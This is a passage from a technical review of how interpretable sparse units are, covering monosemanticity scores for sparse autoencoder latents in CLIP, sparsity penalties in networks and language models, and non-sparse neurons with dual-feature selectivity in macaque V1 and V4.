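The printed formula for the last step divides the weighted sum by $N(N-1)$, where $N$ is now the number of images. This can't be how Pach and colleagues obtained their results. Suppose a latent responds at full strength to 20 identical images and to nothing else. The weighted sum is $20 \times 19 = 380$, and dividing by about 2.5 billion gives 0.00000015, although the reported scores go up to 1.00. The results make sense if the divisor is the sum of the weights,

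$$MS = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}.$$

If the distance between two images is $1 - s_{nm}$, then $MS = 1 - D$, where $D$ is the response-weighted mean distance from the first section. The score measures a latent's spread on the manifold, using DINOv2 to measure similarity. The formula doesn't directly include the number of images that activate the latent. A latent that responds equally to everything gets the average similarity of a random pair, and one that responds to a million nearly identical images gets a score close to 1.

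Pach and colleagues compared the score with human judgements. They showed people the 16 most activating images for each of two units and asked, "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" The study had 71 participants and covered 1,000 pairs of units, with each pair decided by a majority vote of three answers. People chose the higher-scoring unit 79.0% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Agreement was only 55.7% when the scores differed by less than 0.1. For differences between 0.8 and 0.9, the main text reports 93.5% agreement, while the detailed results show agreement on all 63 pairs.

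These answers show that DINOv2 and people mostly agree about which sets of images look alike. The study didn't test whether people could predict a unit's responses. Participants also saw only the strongest responses, so the study provides little evidence about the many weaker ones that contribute to the score.

### The best latents and the typical ones

The best neuron in CLIP's final output scored 0.01, compared with 0.57 for the best latent of the narrowest BatchTopK autoencoder and 1.00 for the best latents of the widest ones. These are maximums over hundreds or thousands of units, and the averages are much lower. The table gives the maximum and average scores for autoencoders on the final output with $K = 20$. The second column is the average number of validation images that activate a latent, calculated from the width and the number of active latents per image.

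| Width | Images per latent | BatchTopK, best | BatchTopK, average | Matryoshka, best | Matryoshka, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,300 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 650 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 320 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 160 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 80 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| 64 | 23 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.13 |

A typical latent scores between 0.12 and 0.23, above the neurons' 0.01 but far below the best examples. As the autoencoder gets wider, its latents respond to fewer images, but their average score rises only up to a width of 4 to 8 and then falls. Latents that respond to fewer images are therefore not always more compact.

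A comparison between layers supports this. BatchTopK latents at a width of 1 had an average score of 0.03 after CLIP's 11th layer and 0.14 after its 22nd. Both autoencoders had 1,024 latents with about 20 active per image, so their latents were active equally often on average. The score may be lower after the 11th layer because latents in earlier layers represent colours and textures, which occur in photographs with dissimilar DINOv2 embeddings. Such latents could still be easy to interpret.

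Reducing the number of active latents per image had a clearer effect. The average score was 0.37 with one active latent, 0.19 with 10, 0.16 with 20 and 0.07 with 50. Sparser autoencoders also reproduced less of the variance in the activations, 31% with one active latent compared with 75% with 50. The caption gives the width as 16, but the results for 20 active latents match those of the Matryoshka autoencoder with a width of 1.

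The effect can't be due to rarity alone. With one active latent per image and a width of 1, the average latent responds to about 60 validation images. With 20 active latents and a width of 16, it responds to about 80, but its average score is only 0.19, half that of the first configuration. The difference probably arises because a latent that is the only one active for an image must represent the whole image, so images that activate the same latent look alike overall, much like the images in a K-means cluster. When 20 latents are active per image, two images can have one latent in common and differ in the other 19.

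So a low $K$ produces compact latents partly by making each one describe entire images, which isn't necessarily an improvement. A latent for dogs in general would score lower than one for a dog on grass next to a red ball, but the general latent would be more useful for understanding the network.

The score of 0.01 for CLIP's own neurons may also understate how clear their strongest responses are. These neurons' activations are almost never exactly zero, and rescaling sets only the lowest ones to 0, so an ordinary image may get a weight of around 0.5. Suppose a neuron responds at full strength to 100 photographs of parrots and has a rescaled activation of 0.5 for the other 49,900 images. Pairs of parrots then make up about 0.002% of the total weight, so the neuron's score is almost the same as for random pairs, even though its strongest responses are all to parrots.

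This is the sensitivity to a constant background response described in the first section. It would explain why the best and the worst neurons in CLIP's final output both score 0.01. The low scores show that the neurons respond to nearly everything, but not whether a neuron's strongest responses share a theme. A fairer comparison would set all but the strongest 2.6% of each neuron's responses to zero before computing the score, which matches 20 active latents out of 768. Pach and colleagues planned to release the activations of the units in their user study, which would be enough to try this.

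At the other extreme, a latent can get a score of 1 if it responds to only two validation images and they are nearly identical. The score then depends on a single pair, whose similarity is close to 1. This could realistically happen at a width of 64, where the average latent responds to 23 images and some presumably respond to far fewer. The score of the worst BatchTopK latent on the final output also fell from 0.01 at a width of 1 to −0.10 at a width of 64. If averages over few pairs were simply more variable, the highest scores would rise and the lowest would fall in this way.

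No published study appears to have checked how many of the highest scores come from latents that activate on only a few images. At a width of 16, only 10 of 12,288 Matryoshka latents had fewer than 16 activating images in ImageNet's training set. But the validation set is about 25 times smaller, so a latent with 50 activating images in the training set would have about two in the validation set. Researchers could require a minimum number of activating images, or compare each latent with random groups of similar photographs, each containing as many images as the latent activates on.

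The score is also higher for narrow concepts. Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka autoencoder on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of organisms, and sized its groups of latents to match the levels of biological classification. The first three latents averaged 0.06, and the latents added last averaged 0.24. The most activating images of the later latents also tended to come from more closely related species. A latent that responded only to birds, and to all of them, would be easy to interpret, but its images would be more varied than those of a latent for one species of parrot.

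An average over latents gives a latent that fires on only 20 images as much weight as one that fires all the time. Zhang and Wang (2026) examined this problem in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, using hundreds of autoencoders trained on language models. The ten latents that fired most often made up a median of 7.8% of the total activation for an input, and more than 30% in some autoencoders. The latents that contributed most were systematically less interpretable than the others. Stricter sparsity tended to concentrate more of the activation in a few latents. If the same is true of image models, the latents active for a photograph will be less interpretable than the average score suggests.

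We can also check what a latent means by changing its activity and observing the effect. Pach and colleagues did this in LLaVA, a chatbot that uses CLIP to process images. They gave it a blank white image, asked for a short love poem and raised the activity of a latent whose most activating images show pencils. As the activity increased, the poem's subject shifted to the properties of pencils and finally to pencils alone.

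They repeated the intervention with 1,000 latents and asked LLaVA to name what the image showed in one word. The average CLIP similarity between this word and the latent's most activating images rose from 0.212 without the intervention to 0.259 with it. For comparison, the name of an ImageNet category has an average similarity of 0.283 to an image from that category and 0.185 to a random image. So a latent's most activating images help predict what it does inside the system. This evidence that latents are meaningful doesn't depend on those images resembling each other.

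### The choice of similarity measure

The monosemanticity score depends heavily on the network that supplies the embeddings. When Pach and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with a smaller CLIP model, the average score of CLIP's own neurons rose from 0.01 to 0.48, although the neurons and images were the same. The average for Matryoshka latents on the final output with a width of 4 rose from 0.23 to 0.62.

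*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) attributes this to anisotropy, the tendency of some networks' embeddings to point in roughly the same direction, so that even unrelated images have a high cosine similarity. On photographs from 100 ImageNet categories, the average similarity of two images was 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 (another model trained on images and text) and 0.07 for DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2. The monosemanticity scores followed the same order in every comparison in the paper, whichever model the autoencoder decomposed.

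One can partly fix this problem by subtracting the score of a unit that responds equally to everything and dividing by the largest improvement still possible. With the average score of CLIP's own neurons as the baseline, the 0.62 above becomes $(0.62 - 0.48)/(1 - 0.48) = 0.27$ and the 0.23 becomes 0.22. The average latent then scores about the same under both embeddings. Individual latents may still score differently, and rescaling cannot show which embedding is right.

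Anisotropy matters less when all the units in a comparison are scored with the same embedding. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026), for example, describes an autoencoder that gives a concept separate directions for images and text. With embeddings from MetaCLIP, a model similar to CLIP, more of its latents scored high than in other autoencoders. That ranking may well be right, but the scores aren't comparable with scores based on DINOv2.

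Filus and Pokuciński propose a replacement that needs no second network. It describes each image by its active latents, which are those whose activation on the image exceeds their average on the training images. The similarity of two images is the number of active latents they share divided by the number active for at least one of them. If one image activates latents for wings, beaks, feathers and sky, and another for wings, beaks, feathers and branches, they share three out of five, so their similarity is 0.6. A latent's score is the average similarity of the images that activate it. They call this the Tversky monosemanticity score, after the psychologist Amos Tversky, who described similarity in terms of shared and distinctive features.

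This removes the dependence on an embedding, but the similarity between images now depends on the units being tested. The map of faces that Rolls and Tovee derived from their neurons' own responses has the same weakness. The score also depends on the number of active latents. Two images that activate the same latent share at least that one, so with 10 active latents per image their similarity is at least 1/19, or 0.05, but with 64 it can be as low as 1/127, or 0.008. This may partly explain why Filus and Pokuciński found higher scores for some of the sparser autoencoders. A latent for the colour red would also score poorly because red things appear with many different features.

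To compare the two scores, Filus and Pokuciński trained a classifier on the latents of each autoencoder, switched off the latents that mattered most for a category and measured how much accuracy on that category fell. If latents correspond to single concepts, switching off a few should remove a category. They then correlated the fall in accuracy with the average score across 18 autoencoders per model.

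| Model | Latents switched off | Correlation with the Tversky score | Correlation with MS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| CLIP | 4 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| BLIP2 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| BLIP2 | 4 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| DINOv3 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| DINOv3 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The new score did better for CLIP, the most anisotropic model. The old score did better for DINOv3 regardless of how many latents were removed, and for BLIP2 when up to eight were removed. The 18 autoencoders differed in width, number of active latents and how they selected those latents. These settings could influence both scores and the effect of the intervention, so the correlations don't prove that either score measures meaning.

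A less anisotropic embedding would not solve the problem of context, as the earlier example of "apple, orange, android" illustrates. A latent for round things may respond to clocks, oranges and wheels, but the similarity between the embeddings of a clock and an orange does not single out shape as the relevant property.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues also describe what an ideal unit would look like if human similarity did not depend on context. If $d_h$ is the distance between two images according to people, the most interpretable unit $f$ would minimise

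$$\sum_{i,j} \Big|\, d_h(x_i,x_j) - |f(x_i) - f(x_j)| \,\Big|.$$

Under this criterion, the difference between a unit's responses to two images should match how different the images look. For the eight images on a line in the first section, unit C has a perfect value of zero because its response equals the image's position. Unit A, which responds only to two neighbouring images, does worse because it doesn't distinguish among the other six. The monosemanticity score would rank unit A above unit C. A criterion based on all of a unit's responses can therefore favour a unit that isn't sparse at all.

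### Training the network itself to be sparse

Researchers fit a sparse autoencoder to a network that is already trained, so its latents may partly reflect the decomposition method. They can instead make the network's own units sparse during training and test whether those units become easier to interpret.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* describes an experiment with four image classifiers trained on a small part of ImageNet. The researchers added a penalty on the activations of the last layer before the output, then measured each unit's clarity and polysemanticity. Clarity is the average DINOv2 similarity between the unit's 50 most activating images. For polysemanticity, an algorithm splits these images into two groups, and the measure is high if the groups differ. In user studies, both measures had correlations above 0.74 with people's judgements.

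| Network | Clarity without penalty | Clarity with penalty | Polysemanticity without penalty | Polysemanticity with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 45.0% | 60.2% | 91.5% | 67.0% |
| ResNet50 | 47.7% | 56.4% | 89.3% | 87.7% |
| VGG-13 | 41.8% | 52.1% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| VGG-13 with batch normalisation | 35.6% | 48.0% | 84.8% | 71.8% |

Clarity rose in all four networks, but polysemanticity fell substantially in only two. This is better evidence than a correlation between existing units, because the researchers changed the penalty and kept the rest of the training the same. However, the comparison doesn't include how often the units were active afterwards, so the size of the improvement can't be related to the change in sparseness. Dropout, which here randomly switched off 40% of the units during training, also raised the clarity of VGG-13, from 41.8% to 47.1%, about half the effect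 of the penalty.

Clarity also measures closeness, so the experiment shows that a sparsity penalty makes a unit's strongest images more alike. It does not show whether the penalty makes the unit's responses easier to predict, which researchers have tested more directly in a language model.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained small language models on short children's stories. Each of the five layers had a block of neurons that processed one word or part of a word at a time. In the main model, each block had 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active could respond. To test a neuron, a separate language model described it from text that strongly activated it. The model then used the description to predict which of 20 new pieces of text would activate the neuron. Ten of the 20 did.

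The decisions were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model, 66.7% for a model with as many neurons but no limit on their activity, and 56.5% for a model with no limit and only 256 neurons per block. Guessing would give 50%. Adding neurons therefore helped, but sparsity helped more. Each figure comes from 100 randomly chosen neurons, and the difference between the first two is much larger than their margins of error.

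This test fits the definition of an interpretable unit better than the monosemanticity score does, because it requires predictions about new examples. It still favors neurons that rarely activate. If a neuron responds only to mentions of loud noises, ten random pieces of text that don't activate it will hardly ever mention noise, so they are easy to rule out. When a neuron is active half the time, the text that doesn't activate it may be much more similar to the text that does. Some of the 20-point difference may therefore come from easier questions, and a test using non-activating examples chosen to resemble the activating ones would show how much.

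Korznikov and colleagues estimate that reducing the number of active neurons in a language model from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times as many neurons to predict text equally well. They also trained an ordinary dense block to imitate a sparse one, and each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. The superposition hypothesis predicts this mixing when a network has to represent the same features with fewer neurons.

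The model's sparse neurons are known, so it also offers a rare chance to check sparse autoencoders. A block outputs a list of 256 numbers, which is the sum of eight vectors, one for each active neuron. By the compressed sensing rule, recovering 8 active features out of 8,192 takes about $8 \log(1024) = 55$ numbers if the constant is 1, so 256 should be plenty. Korznikov and colleagues trained an autoencoder on these outputs with the correct number of latents and the correct number active at once. It reconstructed the outputs with an error of only 3.8%, but the average cosine similarity between a neuron's vector and the closest dictionary element was 0.465. Random directions would give about 0.24, and perfect recovery would give 1.

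A transcoder, which predicts a block's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output from itself, reached 0.709. The autoencoder's poor result is consistent with the proof that simple encoders fall short of optimal recovery. The neurons' vectors may also be less favourable for recovery than the random vectors that compressed sensing theory usually assumes. An autoencoder can be sparse and reconstruct its input almost perfectly without finding the units that produced it.

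## Neurons in macaque V1 and V4 that are not sparse but have clear preferences

Recordings from the visual cortex provide the strongest evidence that a unit can be interpretable without being sparse. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) report in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* that many neurons in macaque V1 and V4 respond to most natural images to some degree. Yet the images that activate such a neuron most strongly resemble one another, and so do the images that activate it least. The paper calls this dual-feature selectivity, meaning that one kind of feature raises the neuron's firing rate above baseline and another lowers it below baseline.

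### Digital twins of V1 and V4 neurons

Finding the images at both ends of a neuron's response range requires testing far more images than an animal can look at. Karantzas and colleagues recorded 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4, from two monkeys per area. The monkeys saw 7,500 to 15,000 images per session, each for 120 milliseconds. The researchers then used the recordings to train a digital twin, a network that predicts each neuron's response to any image.

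A digital twin has two parts, a core and a readout. The core is a network already trained to classify photographs, which turns an image into feature maps. Each neuron has its own readout, which learns where the neuron's receptive field lies and how to weight the features there. For V1, the core was the first layer of a ConvNeXt network, and training also adjusted it to fit the recordings. For V4, the core was part of a ResNet-50 and stayed fixed.

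The researchers kept a neuron if its twin's predictions correlated above 0.4 with its average responses to repeated test images. This left 443 V1 neurons (98%) and 205 V4 neurons (52%). The criterion is lenient, since a twin with a correlation of 0.4 explains only 16% of the variance in those averages.

One of eLife's reviewers thought that the loss of half the V4 neurons might cast doubt on the V4 results. The researchers replied that the loss came from the complexity of V4 neurons and from information missing from the model, such as the surroundings of the cropped images. They also argued that keeping only well-predicted neurons protects the conclusions. That is true for the neurons they kept, but the other half could behave differently. Still, the selection probably didn't favour non-sparse neurons, because the twins' accuracy was only weakly related to sparseness.

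### A continuum of sparseness

Karantzas and colleagues measured lifetime sparseness as the skewness of each neuron's predicted responses to 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. They called a neuron non-sparse if its skewness was below 2, the value for an exponential distribution. Skewness suits these neurons because a constant background rate doesn't affect it.

The skewness values formed a continuum with no gap at the cut-off of 2, and their distributions were similar in V1 and V4. With this cut-off, 315 of the V1 neurons (71%) and 168 of the V4 neurons (82%) were non-sparse. The researchers say they chose it for convenience. A reviewer asked to see neurons with skewness values around 2, since the examples were all clear-cut. The researchers clarified the text and stated that the key findings don't depend on the exact cut-off, but they added no analysis with other cut-offs.

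Skewness calculated from the recorded responses to test images correlated moderately with the predictions (0.54 in V1 and 0.66 in V4). Very close agreement would be surprising with only 75 test images for V1 and 150 for V4, because a neuron that responds to one image in a thousand has a 93% chance of responding to none of 75. The share of non-sparse neurons may also be overestimated, because electrodes tend to miss neurons that rarely fire.

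Neurons that fired more while the animal looked at a grey screen were less sparse. This can be explained by a simple model in which a neuron's input follows a bell curve over natural images, with some features raising it and others lowering it. If the baseline is high enough for the firing rate to follow the input both up and down, the skewness of the firing rate is 0. If the neuron is silent whenever the input is below average, the skewness is 1.6. If it fires only when the input is more than one standard deviation above average, the skewness is 4.1.

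All three versions of this neuron have the same most activating images, so however similar those images are, they don't show that the neuron is sparse. This is a problem for any attempt to infer sparseness from a unit's top few images, as Klindt and colleagues do with their map.

Another laboratory has found mostly non-sparse neurons. *A Tale of Two Tails* (Gondur, Stan and colleagues, 2026) reports a median skewness of 0.87 for 219 V4 neurons, and medians of 1.17 for V1, 0.41 for V4 and 0.69 for inferior temporal cortex in public datasets. In a ResNet-50, by contrast, the median rose from 0.99 in an early layer to 2.06 in a middle layer and 4.43 in a late layer. A relation between sparseness and interpretability in the late layers of such a network may therefore not hold in the cortex.

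Some of the low values may come from the recording method. Karantzas and colleagues describe the V4 recordings of Gondur and colleagues as multi-unit, meaning one electrode can pick up several neurons at once. If five independent neurons each have a skewness of 2, their summed activity has a skewness of only 0.89. Karantzas and colleagues checked by hand that their own macaque recordings came from single neurons, so this concern applies less to their data.

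### What the least activating images have in common

To find each neuron's preferences, Karantzas and colleagues ranked the 1.2 million photographs by its predicted response and generated feature visualisations for the highest and lowest predicted responses. They gave all the images the same overall contrast within the receptive field, because otherwise the least activating images might just have been faint. After a reviewer's objection, they acknowledged that this doesn't remove every effect of contrast, especially on suppression.

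The images that most activated V1 neurons contained edges and stripes of a particular orientation. The least activating images also contained clear patterns, but these differed from the preferred ones in orientation, fineness, texture or the position of light and dark stripes. In V4, the most activating images contained curved contours, textures and colour combinations, and some patterns that looked like eyes or branches. The least activating images contained other contours, textures and colours.

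For each non-sparse neuron, the researchers used DreamSim to measure how similar its ten most activating images were to each other and to random images, then did the same for its ten least activating images. In both groups, the images were more similar to each other than to random images, and by about the same amount. The difference was significant for both groups in all 168 V4 neurons. In V1, it was significant for the most activating images in 293 of 315 neurons and for the least activating images in 281.

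These comparisons used 200,000 computer-generated scenes instead of photographs. Each scene showed one of ten simple objects, such as a cone or a cube, covered in one texture against a background of another. Similar textures may be easier to find among these scenes than among photographs. But the researchers masked the images to show only the region around the receptive fields, so differences elsewhere don't affect the similarity.

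Random images are also a weak baseline. A V4 twin computes a weighted sum of network features and passes it through a strictly increasing function. Even with random weights, the images with the highest sums would probably share some features, and so would those with the lowest. DreamSim is itself built from vision networks, so it might well rate the images within each group as similar. Applying the same analysis to twins with random weights would show how much of the coherence is specific to real neurons.

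Karantzas and colleagues simulated two textbook models of V1 neurons. The simulated simple cell multiplies an image by a striped pattern and adds up the result. Among images of equal contrast, its response is highest for the pattern and lowest for the pattern's photographic negative, so its least activating images were highly structured, with stripes of the preferred orientation but with light and dark reversed. The simulated complex cell squares the responses to several shifted versions of the pattern and adds them. Any image without the pattern therefore gives a response near zero, and the least activating images had nothing in common.

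Any linear filter whose output can fall below the baseline has a structured low end, so having one is not remarkable in itself. The researchers reply that the least activating images of real V1 neurons differ from the preferred ones in more than the position of the stripes. This rules out the two textbook models, but not a linear filter that gives positive weights to one pattern and negative weights to a different one. Such a filter may be close to what dual-feature selectivity is.

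### Do these images suppress real neurons?

A twin can rank images at the low end even if the neuron it models is silent for all of them, so its predictions need checking against recordings. For each neuron, Karantzas and colleagues looked up the recorded response to the test image with the lowest predicted response. This response was typically below baseline in non-sparse neurons but could rank anywhere in sparse ones, which suggests that the lowest predictions for sparse neurons mean little. Separately trained twins, with a different design for V4, also predicted very low responses to the least activating images.

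However, the animals never saw the extreme images from the large collection. In the June 2026 version of the paper, the researchers wrote that their conclusions "rely partially" on simulated responses. They changed this to "rely heavily" in the final version, published in November.

Gondur and colleagues ran the missing experiment in V4. They trained networks to predict V4 responses and used them to choose, from 500,000 images, the ten predicted to activate each neuron most and the ten predicted to activate it least. They showed these images to the monkey in a later session. The median response to the images predicted to activate a neuron most exceeded 98.5% of its responses to random photographs, while the median response to those predicted to activate it least exceeded only 5.5%.

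The suppressive images also lowered firing below its level during the blank screen that followed. A neuron may fire more briefly when a suppressive image disappears, which would exaggerate this difference. But the ranking against random photographs doesn't depend on the blank screen, so there is good evidence that V4 neurons have predictable least-activating images.

### A map with two anchors

Even if a neuron's most activating images resemble each other, and so do its least activating images, the responses in between could follow no particular order. To examine these responses, Karantzas and colleagues mapped the 200,000 generated scenes separately for each neuron. An image's horizontal position is its DreamSim similarity to the neuron's least activating image, and its vertical position is its similarity to the most activating one. They coloured each map by the neuron's predicted response.

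For example, suppose a neuron's most activating image shows a curved contour and its least activating image shows green dots. An image with a similarity of 0.7 to the contour and 0.2 to the dots lies towards the top left of the plot, and one with these values swapped lies towards the bottom right. For many non-sparse V4 neurons, the response fell gradually from the top left to the bottom right, whereas for most sparse neurons it depended mainly on the vertical position, which is the similarity to the most activating image.

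Unlike t-SNE, such a map uses measured similarities as its coordinates, so adding or removing other images doesn't move a point, and crowded regions aren't stretched. But it can place dissimilar images together, which t-SNE is designed to avoid. A brick wall and a patch of fur, for example, would lie at the same point if both had a similarity of 0.3 to each anchor. The map therefore shows how a unit's responses change with similarity to two chosen images, but not how widely those responses are spread over the manifold.

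The researchers measured how well a linear formula predicts the response $r(x)$ to an image $x$,

$$r(x) \approx b_0 + b_1\, s(x, x_{\max}) + b_2\, s(x, x_{\min}),$$

where $s$ is the DreamSim similarity, $x_{\max}$ and $x_{\min}$ are the two anchors, and $b_0$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are fitted constants. The table gives the average share of variance that the formula explains in V4 ($R^2$).

| Anchors | Non-sparse V4 neurons | Sparse V4 neurons |
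|---|---|---|
| The neuron's most and least activating images | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Two random images | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Replacing either anchor (the most or the least activating image) with a random image made the predictions significantly worse for non-sparse neurons, whereas only the most activating image affected the predictions for sparse neurons. This fits the idea that features at both ends of a non-sparse neuron's activation range influence its response.

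The formula leaves an average of 77% of the variance unexplained even in non-sparse neurons. It predicts the responses of the twins, which have no noise, so noise can't account for the unexplained variance. If a twin captures half of the variance in a real neuron's average responses, the two anchors would capture only about a tenth. Similarity to the two anchors explains part of a graded response but is far from a full description of the neuron, so the paper's description of these responses as "approximately linear" is generous.

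The comparison with random anchors is also a weaker test than it seems. In another analysis, Karantzas and colleagues found that one neuron's extreme images tend to drive other neurons strongly or weakly too, including neurons in another monkey, while random images don't. A different neuron's extreme images might therefore predict responses better than random images do. Using them as anchors would test whether the pair is specific to the neuron.

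A straight-line formula fits gradual changes well and sharp peaks badly, so the lower figure for sparse neurons doesn't mean that their responses are less orderly. In the first section's example of eight images on a line, with images 1 and 8 as anchors, the formula explains all of the variance for the graded unit C but only 57% for the compact unit A.

The formula explained less of the variance in V1 than in V4, even though the V1 twins were more accurate. Karantzas and colleagues suggest that DreamSim represents colour and texture better than the simple patterns that matter in V1. This is plausible, but it makes the map much weaker evidence for V1 than for V4. A reviewer also questioned applying DreamSim, which was trained on human judgements, to monkeys. The researchers point to evidence that humans and macaques judge similarity alike, and they are developing a measure based on macaque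 responses.

### Mice and the published reviews

Karantzas and colleagues repeated part of the analysis in eight mice, recording from V1 and two neighbouring visual areas. They kept 999 of 1,074 neurons by the same criterion. Sparseness again formed a continuum, and neurons with higher baselines were again less sparse. The most and least activating images both looked coherent, but the researchers judged this by eye. They did not repeat the DreamSim comparison or the two-anchor map, so the evidence for gradual responses comes only from monkeys.

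eLife's editors called the work "a fundamental advance" and the evidence compelling. One reviewer was more reserved about its novelty, noting that earlier studies had already found suppression that depends on features. The reviewer also wasn't sure that the term "dual-feature selectivity" was a major conceptual advance. The researchers added a citation and discussed the earlier work at greater length, but the revision contained no new analyses. The reviewer accepted these changes.

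The reviewer's doubt doesn't affect what the work implies for the sparseness hypothesis. Earlier studies could have shown that particular features suppress neurons without showing how common non-sparse neurons are, or how similar the images at each end of a neuron's response range look.

### Smooth landscapes

The gradual responses on the two-anchor maps resemble what Wang and Ponce called tuning landscapes in a 2022 study of the visual pathway from V1 to the inferior temporal cortex. Each point in a tuning landscape is an image, and the height at that point is a neuron's response to that image. In a smooth landscape, similar images evoke similar responses.

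Smoothness alone doesn't show whether a neuron is sparse. A neuron's response can vary smoothly across images whether it rises in only one region of image space and is flat elsewhere, or changes gradually across the whole space. The two cases can look the same near the peak response, so telling them apart requires images far from the peak.

Gondur and colleagues traced a path between the least and the most activating images for a model of a V4 neuron. They linked each of 30 million images to its 1,000 nearest neighbours, measured by the features of a ResNet-50, and moved from neighbour to neighbour. The photographs along the path change gradually, and so does the response. The path is a useful illustration, but it is built from small steps between similar images, so its smoothness is weak evidence that the neuron's responses are smooth in general.

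The landscape also depends on the collection of images. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (Wang and Ponce, 2026) used neurons' responses to guide two image generators, one emphasising texture and the other objects. V1 and V4 neurons aligned more strongly with the texture generator. Many neurons in the posterior inferior temporal cortex responded equally well to images from both, apparently because the two kinds of image shared local patterns. This gives some support for testing V4 neurons with textured scenes. It also suggests that a similarity measure based on whole objects could make their preferred images look more scattered than they are.

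### Predicting responses from both ends

Karantzas and colleagues do not show that people can predict what a non-sparse neuron will do. Gondur and colleagues tested this with models of ten V4 neurons. Participants did a two-choice task and learned after each trial whether they were right. Before starting, they saw the neuron's most activating images, its least activating images, both or neither.

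Participants were right 80.5% of the time on average, and they did best after seeing both kinds of image. Seeing only the most activating images helped no more than seeing none, although participants without examples could still learn from the feedback. But for ten ResNet-50 units, the most activating images alone helped as much as both kinds together.

This is direct evidence that units can be interpretable without being sparse, though it comes from only ten model neurons. The researchers used models because real V4 responses were too noisy for people to predict. The result also shows a limitation of scores that use only the top images, such as the interpretability index of Klindt and colleagues. Such a score can be high for a V4 neuron even though people can learn little about its other responses from the top images alone.

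Gondur and colleagues found a similar result with networks in place of people. They trained networks to imitate model V4 neurons using up to a few thousand images. Training on both the most and the least activating images worked better than training on random images, while training on only the most activating images worked worse. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), which describes monkey visual neurons in words, also uses both the most and the least activating images.

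### Two ends that have little to do with each other

V4 neurons seem harder to describe with one word than a unit that responds more strongly the rounder an object is. Gondur and colleagues compared neurons by 34 properties of their most and least activating images, such as colour, contrast and the orientation of lines. Two neurons with similar most activating images usually had different least activating images, so the features that activate a neuron most and least appeared to be independent. Karantzas and colleagues also saw no consistent relation between the two, though they haven't measured it.

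A V4 neuron might be excited by curves and suppressed by green dots. It resembles a polysemantic unit because describing it takes two unrelated features, but those features push its response in opposite directions. A strong response therefore still indicates curves, and a very weak one indicates green dots. A response near the baseline is ambiguous, because it could mean that neither feature is present or that both are.

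Both groups suggest that this arrangement lets a population represent more with fewer neurons. A neuron that fires for 1% of images and is otherwise silent can convey at most 0.08 bits per image. One with three equally common and perfectly reliable levels of firing conveys 1.58 bits. Gondur and colleagues trained a network to recognise objects from the responses of V4 model neurons. When the network received only the part of each response above a threshold, it needed about 2.5 times as many neurons to reach the same accuracy. The arrangement both groups describe requires a higher firing rate, however, whereas Barlow's argument from economy favours a low one.

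Superposition is another possible explanation. In the earlier example, a car or a horse gives a negative response along the cat direction, but the threshold at zero hides it. A neuron with a high baseline could show such responses by firing below that baseline, and its least activating images would then contain features unrelated to its preferred one. Researchers could test this by training a sparse autoencoder on recordings from many V4 neurons at once and checking whether the features that most excite a neuron and those that most suppress it have separate latents.

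## Concepts that vary continuously and the units that cover them

A sparse autoencoder gives each latent a single direction. This suits features that are either present or absent, such as a cat, but the orientation of a curve or the direction of light varies continuously. It isn't obvious what one sparse unit should represent for a continuous feature.

Suppose a network represents the orientation $\theta$ of a curve as a point on a circle, with coordinates $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. Two units could hold these coordinates and together give the orientation exactly, but neither would be sparse, because each would be zero at only two orientations. Alternatively, local units could divide up the circle, each active on one arc and contributing a direction that points to the middle of that arc. Only one unit would then be active at a time, but there would be an error whenever the orientation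 wasn't exactly in the middle of an arc.

| Local units in the ring | Arc covered by each | Variance lost | Average angle between two orientations that activate a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 18% | 30° |
| 12 | 30° | 2.3% | 10° |
| 24 | 15° | 0.6% | 5° |

Two random orientations are 90° apart on average. The coordinate $\cos\theta$, with 1 added so that it is never negative, has a response-weighted distance $D$ of 72°, compared with 10° for a unit in the ring of 12. The local units are therefore sparser and more compact, and each is easy to label ("curves that bulge to the upper left"), but all 12 are needed to represent orientation.

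### Capturing a manifold or tiling it

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* turns this contrast into a definition. A concept manifold is the set of activations a network produces as one concept varies, such as the circle above. It lies in the network's activation space, unlike the natural image manifold. An autoencoder captures a concept manifold if a small, fixed group $S$ of latents reconstructs every point $x$ on it,

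$$\Big\|x - \sum_{i\in S} z_i(x)\,d_i\Big\| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $z_i(x)$ is the activity of latent $i$ and $d_i$ is its direction. The group may have no more latents than the manifold's linear subspace has dimensions. A circle needs two. A helix needs three, although it is only a curve.

If no such group exists, the latents tile the manifold. In shattering, each region has its own latent, as in the ring. In dilution, several latents are active at each point, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold.

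The paper proves that a low reconstruction error guarantees capture if $k$ dictionary elements span the manifold's subspace and every two elements in the dictionary have a cosine similarity below $1/(2k-1)$, which is one third for a circle. However, the proof assumes an idealised encoder that searches for the best sparse code, and it doesn't show that training finds suitable elements. The ring of 12 violates the similarity condition because neighbouring directions have a cosine similarity of 0.87.

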